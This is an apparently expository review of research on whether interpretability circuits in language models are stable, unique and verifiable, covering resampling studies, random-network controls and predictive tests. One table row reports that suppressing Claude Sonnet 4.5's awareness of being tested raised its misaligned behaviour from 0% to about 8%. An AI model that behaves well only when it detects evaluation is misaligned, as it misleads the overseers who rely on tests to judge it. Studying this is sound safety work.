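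Trott tested two of these possibilities on heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. The heads emerged at about the same time in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Every curve starts low and rises, which makes such high correlations less surprising. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where these heads attend, not what the model uses them for.

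Bali and colleagues compared every attention head with its closest match in the same layer of each retrained model. They scored how similar the two heads' attention was on the same prompts, with 1 meaning identical. In one eight-layer design, the average was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth, and across the deeper designs the heads in the middle layers were the least stable. The residual stream seemed steadier than the heads, but they measured it with a different score, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret.

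These results don't contradict those of Tigges and colleagues, because Bali and colleagues' score would drop if two training runs implemented the same three-step algorithm with different kinds of heads in the middle layers. Their study shows that attention patterns vary, but doesn't establish whether algorithms do. It also shows that "models of this kind" needs a careful definition, because changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, made the heads of the deeper models considerably more consistent between runs, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

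Tigges and colleagues found that models of different sizes used broadly the same algorithm for the Mary and John task. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate token heads, while the circuits in larger models did. Some heads that lower the score of a repeated name helped the Pythia models, although the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small worked against the right answer.

Shao and colleagues went further and tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. Their method learns a table of weights that converts importance scores for the small model's parts into scores for the large model's parts. In the hardest test, they trained the table on five tasks and applied it to a sixth. They then built circuits of increasing size from the top-scoring parts and averaged the circuits' faithfulness. When they used a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters to predict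 circuits in one with 3 billion, the average over the six tasks was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a random table and 0.38 for a standard method applied directly to the larger model.

The apparent advantage over the direct method comes from the two arithmetic tasks, where the direct method did hardly better than the random table. On the other four tasks, the direct method was slightly ahead, averaging 0.44 to 0.41. The table also had to be learned with interventions on the larger model, so the small model's circuits were not sufficient. Predictions were worse when the models differed more in size, and much worse for Qwen-2.5, a different model family. The small model's circuits seem useful for deciding where to look in a model of similar size in the same family.

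Some findings do not carry over between model families. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, found that a DeepSeek model represents the structure of code in its early layers, while a Qwen model does so in its late layers. A researcher who had studied only one of them could have been wrong about where to look in the other, however many exact interventions they had made.

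Automated tools could make this less of a problem by finding circuits in every new model. Trott considers this objection and replies that researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, if only to make sense of the results. Such a theory has a more immediate use in safety work. When a developer replaces a model, an explanation of the old one can suggest which interventions to try first, but researchers have to run them on the new model to get evidence about it.

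## How much circuits change when a study is repeated

If a circuit describes how a model handles a type of sentence, a second team studying the same model should find roughly the same circuit. Early evidence was indirect. In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-scored three published circuits. The scores changed, but they kept the circuits fixed, so the results could not show whether another team would have found the same parts.

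In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search itself. They used three tasks: the Mary and John task, completing a range of years with a later year, and subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. They studied GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, one of which Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

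### Searching again on resampled prompts

For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. This takes two runs of the model for every pair of edge and prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs. Each edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. An edge that moves the output by 0.10 on average might move it by 0.05 on one prompt and 0.15 on the next.

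Few researchers can do millions of runs for every study, so most use edge attribution patching. It estimates the effects of all the edges at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as an internal value changes. It needs only two forward runs and one backward run per prompt. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits with a refinement called EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the ordinary one. They ran the search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts. For each group, they reported the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits, as well as the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

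Across models and tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The average errors were 0.440, 0.300 and 0.150, respectively.

Changing the method while keeping the data fixed sometimes had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared the resulting circuits with a median circuit. The overlap was only 0.071 for one circuit on the Mary and John task and 0.086 for one on the year task.

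The researchers also varied several settings at once for the year task in GPT-2 small, which gave 330 circuits. This result is more encouraging, because only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. A few of these edges seem to be stable, while many others change from circuit to circuit. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits and four edges were in more than 80%, but about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%.

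### What the averages contain

The results for individual tasks and models are less consistent than the averages suggest. Each cell below shows the average Jaccard index, with the circuit error in brackets. Méloux and colleagues give no resampling figures for GPT-2 small on the year task.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Llama | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
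| Year | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| Mary and John | Llama | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Mary and John | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | Not tested |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | Not tested |
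| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | Not tested |
| **Average without agreement** | | **0.43 (0.38)** | **0.75 (0.16)** | **0.80 (0.15)** |

The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts because they considered them too simple, so the three published averages do not cover the same tasks. The last row uses the same tasks for all three averages. In that row, the error for paraphrases no longer looks half as large as the error for new datasets, and the bootstrap looks even worse than it does in the published averages.

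The poor bootstrap result is odd because a new dataset contains as much sampling noise as a bootstrap dataset of the same size, so circuits from new datasets should not agree much better. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism persists when the wording changes, even though individual edges vary with sampling. But this does not explain why the Llama circuits for the Mary and John task had errors of 0.66 and 0.69 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 and 0.22 on new datasets. The comparisons probably differ in some other way, such as the number or source of the prompts. If so, the figure of 0.43 does not measure sampling noise alone.

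Those errors also matter because Yu and Kumbier would screen circuits for predictive accuracy before testing their stability. Four of the six Llama results in the bootstrap column have errors between 0.66 and 0.80, so the circuit disagrees with the model on about two thirds of the prompts or more. A researcher following the Berkeley framework would have discarded these circuits, so their stability is of little interest.

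Even without them, the average Jaccard index is only about 0.6, slightly above the published 0.561. One of the four remaining results is the perfect score for GPT-2 small on agreement, where the circuit found with the default settings consists of a single edge. That edge appeared every time, but one connection out of 32,491 hardly explains how a model matches verbs to subjects. Without this result, the average falls to 0.47.

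The very low overlaps between settings are weaker evidence than they seem, because it is not surprising for poor circuits to differ. The figure of 0.071 comes from a circuit of nine edges and a median circuit of six, which share one of their 14 distinct edges. Both had an error of about 0.7 or more. Five of the seven settings gave circuits with between 3 and 12 edges and an identical error of 0.69, which suggests that none of these circuits was contributing much.

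Differences in circuit size can also lower the index without any disagreement about which edges matter most. In the other Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 448 edges, and its overlap with a median circuit of seven edges was 0.016. This equals 7 ÷ 448, so the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges of the smaller one.

Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models, which would be bad news for work on frontier models, but the evidence is weak. On the agreement task, GPT-2 small has an advantage because its circuit has only one edge. On the Mary and John task, the bootstrap comparison involves Llama circuits that fail the predictive check. With new datasets, where the circuits work reasonably well, the base Llama scored 0.86, close to GPT-2 small's 0.88.

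### Why small errors change the list

The variation in exact effects sounds alarming, but it is compatible with precise averages. Suppose that an edge's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean and that the researcher uses 100 prompts. The standard error of the average is then

0.5 × mean ÷ √100 = 5% of the mean

Most scientists would be happy with that. The difficulty comes from turning the averages into a list.

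Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 1.05, each estimated with a standard error of 0.05, and the cut-off admits only the edge with the larger estimate. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.07, which is larger than the true difference of 0.05. The weaker edge will have the larger estimate in about 24% of repeats. Two repeats will therefore select different edges more than a third of the time, even though both measure each effect to within about 5%.

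The chance of a wrong order depends on the number of prompts and on how much the effects vary:

| Standard deviation across prompts | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Half the mean (typical of exact effects) | 24% | 1% |
| Equal to the mean (at the low end for the approximation) | 36% | 13% |

Assuming independence probably overstates the problem slightly. If both edges tend to have bigger effects on the same prompts, some of the error cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5, the 24% would fall to 16%. But adding prompts only moves the problem to edges with closer effects. With 1,000 prompts and exact effects, two edges that differ by 1.6% will swap places as often as edges that differed by 5% did before.

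An edge with twice the effect of the one at the cut-off would almost certainly stay in the circuit, since the gap would be about nine standard errors. Resampling should therefore keep the strongest edges and change which edges near the cut-off are included, so the cut-off creates much of the instability. These changes near the cut-off would occur even if the model worked the same way on every prompt.

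### What a Jaccard index of 0.8 means

The average index of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively set as their bar is stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits each have k edges and differ by s swaps, their index is

(k − s) ÷ (k + s)

Swapping one edge in a six-edge circuit gives a score of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Two circuits of nine edges or fewer must be identical to score above 0.8. Two 20-edge circuits can differ by two swaps and still pass (0.82), but not by three (0.74), and two 200-edge circuits can differ by 22 swaps.

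The index also makes partial agreement sound worse than it is. The bootstrap result for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small was 0.67. The default circuit has 20 edges, and two circuits of that size score 0.67 if they share 16 edges, which many readers would call fair agreement.

The bar applies to the average over all pairs, which makes it slightly easier to meet. If every repeat gave a six-edge circuit, and any two circuits either matched or differed by one swapped edge, the circuit would pass as long as fewer than 70% of the pairs differed. Still, very large circuits pass a fixed bar more easily, as do circuits so small that there is nothing to vary, such as the single edge for agreement.

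A more serious weakness is that the bar doesn't account for chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives good examples of how this can mislead. Sheng and Fu trained models with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logic proofs. In a typical problem, the model gets proofs of p and of q and has to prove "p and q". Because Sheng and Fu wrote the rules of the task, they could vary names and irrelevant details without changing the reasoning it required.

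They tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights forced to zero used the same circuit. On problems that both models solved, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each model's circuit. The two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666, which looks like strong evidence for a shared circuit.

But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties by head number. Presumably this filled both lists with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and the scores had not changed.

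They also grouped the connections by layer and type and compared the top ten groups. This gave an index of 0.163, against 0.155 for groups drawn at random in proportion to their scores. By this measure, there was no good evidence that the two models shared a circuit.

Repeating the search on a single model gave much higher figures, between 0.78 and 0.80, close to the proposed threshold. In the smaller model, however, random selections of the same size scored between 0.75 and 0.77. An index can be this high by chance when there are few candidates. For example, two random choices of ten items from a pool of twelve have an average index of about 0.72. The repeated searches did rank the groups more consistently than chance would, so they were finding something, but the index of 0.8 was poor evidence of it.

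Sheng and Fu ask researchers to report the type of circuit, the rules for selection and for ties, the cut-off, a random baseline, and the level at which they compare circuits. Reporting these details is more useful than setting a universal pass mark. It would also be easy, since researchers would mostly be writing down decisions they have already made.

### Thousands of settings at once

Most of these studies change one or two things at a time. For the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together: the search objective, the way of removing parts, the corrupted input, the output measure, the cut-off, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before starting. The software could run 15,840 combinations, 7,561 of which produced a circuit.

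The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and the average Jaccard index was 0.14. Only 1% of pairs scored above 0.8. Agreement was poor, but the average was still roughly 45 times the value of about 0.003 expected by chance for circuits of the median size.

Mahale wanted to know whether companies could use circuits to document their systems under the EU's AI Act. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the computation happens and how widely it is spread. The most common statement, from 41% of the settings, was that the computation happens in the early layers and is spread over many parts. The second most common, from 28%, was that it happens in a few parts of the late layers. Two settings chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time.

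The sample of prompts accounted for almost none of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only settings that used the same sample, the figure fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Using the same output measure had the largest effect, but the statements still differed in 59% of pairs. A researcher who ran a bootstrap with one set of choices and found a stable circuit would have missed nearly all of the disagreement. Rewolinski and Yu found the same pattern in their students' data cleaning.

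For a researcher with a specific question, the problem is smaller than these numbers suggest. Mahale's grid varies the method of removing parts, the corrupted inputs and the output measure, and some of these choices change the question being studied. The circuits also ranged from 10 edges to 10,000. If a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, the two have an index of 0.001, so the 4% figure does not show that the circuits differ in their most important edges.

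Mahale accounts for the effect of size by comparing circuits of the same size. The statements differed in 27% of these pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches did find real information about the model. But a regulator would not accept a document if there were more than a one in four chance that another competent analyst would have given a different answer. The study covers one small model and one task, so the rate may differ for others.

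### When the model itself works differently

Low overlap between circuits can also reflect a real difference in how the model handles different prompts. If a model uses one method for short sums and another for long ones, circuits from the two kinds of prompt should differ. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats stability as a property of the model rather than of the study, and asks whether a model applies the same circuit to different versions of a task.

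Sun avoids the cut-off by keeping a score for every edge, and calls the result a soft circuit. He compares two soft circuits by ranking the edges in each by score and calculating the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

In one experiment, Sun studied the addition of two numbers in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model in which he counted more than 79,000 edges. He divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, from one to eight. When he linked groups whose rankings correlated at 0.6 or higher, they formed about five families. Problems with a longer first number mostly fell into one family, and those with a longer second number into another.

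The order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, so a model with a single general method should be equally accurate either way. Gemma was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that the circuits really differed, because Sun measured accuracy separately and noise in the search would not be expected to correlate with it.

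The number of families is less certain than the difference in accuracy. With a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.6, all 64 groups belong to one family. The correlation also gives the tens of thousands of unimportant edges as much weight as the few that matter. Sun shows that circuits and accuracy change together, but does not show that the change in circuits causes the errors.

Another experiment shows why a stable circuit is not always a good sign. Sun gave Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model, logical expressions built from "True", "False" and words such as "not". If an expression contains only "not", brackets make no difference to its value. Phi-1.5 nevertheless used different circuits with and without brackets, and adding brackets cut its accuracy by 40%, so the change of circuit was a symptom of failure. If an expression also contains "and", brackets can change its value. For example, "not (False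 and False)" is true, but "(not False) and False" is false. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its accuracy held up, so here the change was a sign of competence.

Researchers can tell noise from a real difference by repeating the circuit search both within and across kinds of prompt. If the circuits agree within each kind but differ across kinds, the difference probably lies in the model. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports this pattern for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates fell into two groups and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

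A dataset that mixes such groups can make a search look erratic. Each resample contains a slightly different share of the two kinds of prompt, so edges from either circuit may move above or below the cut-off. This might explain why the overlaps Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small sometimes clustered around more than one value. They point out that a few borderline edges could have the same effect.

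If repeating a study on the same kind of prompt already yields different circuits, differences between the circuits for different kinds of prompt prove little. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found this variation between repeats and suggests keeping only the edges that appear in most of them.

The circuits in the copying study were interchangeable, but Mahale concluded that the circuits in his grid were not. In a test of what they do, his circuits agreed barely more than chance, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both results may be right, because the copying study changed only the words and kept the search method fixed, whereas Mahale changed the method, including the output measure that defines what a circuit should reproduce. Overlap was low in both cases, so overlap alone could not have distinguished them.

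### Whether intervention is at fault

Defenders of interventions can accept all of these numbers and still argue that they aren't evidence against interventions, because an intervention's effect on a single prompt can be measured exactly. On this view, the instability comes from fast approximations, which estimate the effect without intervening, and from selection rules, which reduce a long list of effects to a short list of edges.

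There is good evidence against the approximations. Edge attribution patching's estimates varied more from prompt to prompt, relative to their mean, than the exact effects they approximate. *Demystifying Variance* also identifies a fault in EAP-IG. The method multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the ordinary one, as if the activation changed at a constant rate.

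In a hypothetical example, one edge's activation rises by 1, all in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2. The gradient in the second half is 0. The edge changes the output by 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 because the average gradient is 1. A second edge's activation rises steadily by 1 with a constant gradient of 1.5, so its effect and its score are both 1.5. EAP-IG therefore ranks the second edge above the first, even though the first has the larger effect.

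The paper's replacement, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs at that step, which gives 2 and 1.5. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, without extra computation.

Some of the trouble also comes from how researchers score circuits. *Demystifying Variance* describes one agreement prompt on which a circuit of 31 edges missed the full model's behaviour by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 8,000%. Faithfulness is a ratio, and scores this extreme usually occur when the full model assigns nearly equal probabilities to the two verb forms, because dividing by a number close to zero makes a small error look enormous. On the prompts with the worst scores, the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than on other prompts.

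Méloux and colleagues answer that exact effects also vary between prompts, and that any method for finding a small circuit has to average the effects and then select. This is true but less damaging than it sounds. With enough prompts, a researcher can measure the average exact effect as precisely as necessary. Edges whose effects are still too close to separate are practically tied, and the researcher can report them as such. The instability then comes mostly from requiring a yes or no for each edge, which intervening on a model does not require.

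Direct tests also support the defence. Sheng and Fu found almost no overlap between the most important individual weights in their two models. Yet in 16 of 18 cases, removing those weights hurt performance more than removing comparable random weights, so the weights identified in each model mattered in that model. In another test, they removed the parts that appeared only in circuits for multi-step proofs. Accuracy on those proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on simple proofs stayed above 99%.

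Direct tests of a circuit have to be strict to be reliable evidence. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every connection that leaves a selected part, including connections that the search did not select. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Under such a lenient test, very different sets of connections could all seem to reproduce the model.

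The reply fails when the instability comes from a change in what is being measured. Even exact interventions measure different effects if they use different corrupted inputs, so better approximation won't make their results agree. Méloux and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 small by corrupting the inputs with random noise of varying strength. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at a moderate level. Changing the template causes the same problem if the new template activates a different circuit.

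Both sides could accept results reported as the average effect of each edge with its margin of error, separately for each template and corrupted input. A short list of edges could follow as a summary, with those near the cut-off marked as uncertain. Méloux and colleagues similarly propose describing a distribution over possible circuits. They also suggest search methods that favour edges with steady effects, but these methods might drop an edge that is essential for one template and idle in the others, because its effect would look unsteady.

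More prompts and better approximations may not narrow the possible circuits to one. Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, in which several explanations would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because sampling noise and approximation error could account for some of the variation.

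## Whether a false explanation can pass these tests

A circuit may be wrong even if it reappears every time researchers repeat the study, or if it predicts the model's output on new prompts, though a circuit that changes every time gives more direct reason for doubt. To find out which false explanations can pass a test, researchers can run the method on a network with nothing in it to explain, or look for a rival explanation that passes the same test.

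### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any method that finds a learned skill in it has produced a false positive. In the paper's example, the researchers randomised all of BERT's weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for signs of sentiment. Some patterns of activity correlated with whether a sentence was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

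A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe probably succeeds for a different reason. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can learn which patterns go with praise, much as it could from the words themselves.

The paper collects similar failures from across the field. Saliency maps can look just as plausible for a network with randomised weights. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features that people can try to name, find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. For methods based on interventions, the paper cites exhaustive searches that found several incompatible explanations of the same small random network, and a proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks.

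The searches of small networks are weaker evidence than they seem. Those networks happened to compute a logical function such as "A or B" before any training, so an explanation of how they do it could be true. The result on causal abstraction is more serious, because researchers who allow a flexible enough match between an algorithm and a network's activations can get a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even when the network does not implement the algorithm.

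The paper proposes that researchers run the same method on many randomised copies of the network and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, which is just below the customary threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on three probing studies, with 100 random copies in each. In the sentiment study, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. In the part-of-speech study, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In the third study, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They explained about 45% of the variation using only the word embeddings,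 the values the model looks up for each word before its first layer. Layers with random weights lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the model. Most of the geographic information the probes found was already in the word embeddings.

These results show that a probe's success is poor evidence that BERT's layers computed the information about sentiment, but they don't show that BERT lacks that information.

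Full randomisation is less useful for the Mary and John circuit, because a random copy of GPT-2 small would have no consistent preference for "Mary" and so no behaviour for a circuit to explain. The paper also suggests milder controls, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating the activations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each control rules out a different alternative, so researchers need to report which one they used. No control of this kind can show which of two explanations of the same trained network is correct.

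### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tried to count every explanation a network allows. This is feasible only for tiny networks, so they trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network by itself and keeping the parts that gave the right answer on every input. They found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates such as "A and B", and found an average of 535.8 readings, or about 45,500 in total.

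They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that behaved like each step under interchange interventions. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 100%, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading. Networks that computed several functions at once had fewer explanations, but training a network more thoroughly made little difference. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

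Many of these explanations differ less than the counts suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas, and four passed. One has "A or B" in one neuron and "not both" in another. A second has "neither" and "both" in the same two neurons, which is the same information with the labels reversed. They also list 24 readings of one circuit in this network. Two differ only in what the output neuron would do if both neurons feeding it were off, which never happens on a real input. A researcher could distinguish these two readings by switching both neurons off.

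Other differences are real. In the same network, two neurons each carried "A or B", and intervening on either one had the effects that the algorithm predicted. An explanation that included only one of them would have passed with a perfect score. Still, the test rejected 52 of the 56 formulas.

Choosing the simplest explanation, the obvious remedy, still left more than one candidate in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also question why an entirely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more neuron. They acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at a larger scale should show why.

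### Two circuits for Mary and John

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that the problem persists in GPT-2. They require a circuit to work with every other edge set to zero. Their search gives each of the model's more than 32,000 edges a switch and adjusts the switches until a circuit with few edges picks the right name. After finding one circuit, they search again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

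The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.041, while two random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmark tasks, the paired circuits had accuracies between 91% and 100% and Jaccard indices between 0.05 and 0.11.

The search also found different circuits without the penalty. In 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, the circuits for the Mary and John task averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways to carry out a task, and that researchers should stop presenting it as "the" mechanism. They also argue on theoretical grounds that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with model size that some very different sets of edges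 will add up to almost the same output.

Chen and colleagues are right that a circuit's accuracy does not make it unique, but their data also suggest that the circuits share a core. If the 20 circuits had been selected at random, almost certainly no edge would have appeared in all of them. Even with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone picked the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them were enough for 86.7% accuracy. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using those three edges, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%.

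They reply that the core is essential only when the prompts mix two orders of names. When they searched separately on sentences that mention Mary first and on sentences that mention John first, they found good circuits without the three edges. But searching separately makes the task easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can succeed by copying that name without detecting which name occurs twice.

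The three-edge circuit is a good example of a misleading explanation. It runs from the input to the first MLP, from there to an attention head near the end of the model, and from that head to the output. No edge gives the head information about where to attend, so it has to weight all the earlier words equally and add up their contributions. It presumably lowers a name's score each time the name appears, which would lower "John" twice and "Mary" only once. Wang and colleagues described a different mechanism, in which name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. A circuit that counts names can therefore agree with the full model on most prompts without working the way the model does.

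This also raises a doubt about the larger circuits. A search that adjusts thousands of switches until a circuit works may build a new solution from the model's parts instead of finding the one the model uses. Chen and colleagues say their circuits are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. But a circuit's success with the rest of the model set to zero is weak evidence about what happens when the whole model is running.

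One of their own tests also suggests that the model does not simply have two independent mechanisms. When they removed either circuit from the full model, the remaining edges picked the right name only about 46% of the time, even though those edges included more than 90% of the other circuit, which had a perfect score by itself. Either the 96 shared edges account for much of each circuit's performance, or the rest of the model interferes with the circuit that is left.

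The standard a circuit has to meet also affects how many rivals it has. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. The least similar pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.06 when circuits only had to pick the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. They describe the second result as only apparent stability, because the broader goal rewards edges that have nothing to do with the task. The higher similarity could equally be because a stricter test excludes more of the wrong circuits.

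### How a stable result can be false

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose input, X, is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Setting one part to zero while the other keeps running leaves the output equal to X, so the circuits "A only" and "B only" are equally faithful and equally small.

Suppose a search method goes through the parts in alphabetical order and removes each one it can without changing the output. It removes A, because B still carries X, and then has to keep B. If the researcher repeats the search on 100 bootstrapped datasets that contain both values of X, the search will return B every time. The average Jaccard index will be 1, and the circuit will make no mistakes on held-out inputs.

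The researcher might then report that the network works through B, not A. This is false, because A and B do exactly the same thing. A colleague who went through the parts in reverse order would find A every time, with the same perfect scores. Preferring smaller circuits would not help. The paper proves that no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

Widely used tools make arbitrary choices of this kind. By default, ACDC goes through the heads in each layer in numerical order, although the numbers mean nothing. Chen and colleagues shuffled only that order. Their circuits for the Mary and John task had 353 edges on average, with 174 edges appearing in every circuit and 608 in at least one. Someone who always used the default order would not have seen this variation. Sorting tied attention heads by number, as Sheng and Fu's program did, is similarly arbitrary.

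Yu and Kumbier's framework can catch this kind of error, because they want researchers to vary arbitrary choices such as the order of a search. But someone has to think of varying the order, since a bootstrap changes only the data. Even after discovering that A and B are interchangeable as circuits, the researcher cannot tell from the instability whether the network uses one of them or both.

### What a correct prediction rules out

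Researchers who ask for a predictive check may mean quite different tests. They may want a circuit that matches the model on new prompts, an explanation that lets a reader predict what the model will do, a forecast of where the model will fail, or an explanation that helps with a practical problem. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* favours the last of these. The table gives an experiment of each kind.

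| Prediction | Experiment | Result | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit will match the model on new prompts | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tried circuits from one variant of a task on another variant | Both circuits carried over in 43 of 136 pairs | One of two redundant circuits, described as the only one |
| A reader will be able to say what the model does | GPT-4o answered held-out questions about regression models from their printed descriptions | 71% right for the HingeEBM model, 17% for TabPFN | A readable summary that leaves out part of the calculation |
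| The model will fail on a certain kind of input | Wang and colleagues repeated both names in the Mary and John sentences | "John" ranked above "Mary" 23% of the time, against 0.4% in the control | A correct rule about names with a wrong account of the heads |
| Changing something inside the model will solve a practical problem | Anthropic's researchers altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested | Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% | A change that works through a side effect |

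A check on new prompts is good at exposing circuits that fit only the prompts used to find them. But it cannot distinguish "A only" from "B only" in the small network, because both are right on every input.

GPT-4o could do well in the regression experiment even when the description was a simplification. Simulatability shows that an explanation is useful to its reader, but it doesn't establish whether the reader has learned how the model works.

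The forecast about repeated names is a harder test, because there was no sign in the model's ordinary performance that it would fail on such sentences. Yet Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The result supports the rule "pick the name that occurs once" much more strongly than the claim that 26 particular heads carry it out.

### The case for practical tasks

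Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a nearly complete account of how a network works. In late 2025 it announced that it had given up this aim to work on problems where researchers can measure success. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues that the work should have objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals. The team calls these "proxy tasks" because they stand in for problems with future models that nobody can study yet.

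The main argument is that researchers can easily fool themselves. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and got better at reconstructing a model's activations from the autoencoders' features. But the reconstruction was never perfect, and nobody could say how much error was too much. The researchers learned more by testing their prediction that a classifier built from these features would hold up better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. It mostly didn't. The team now considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, but less useful when researchers already know what they want to study.

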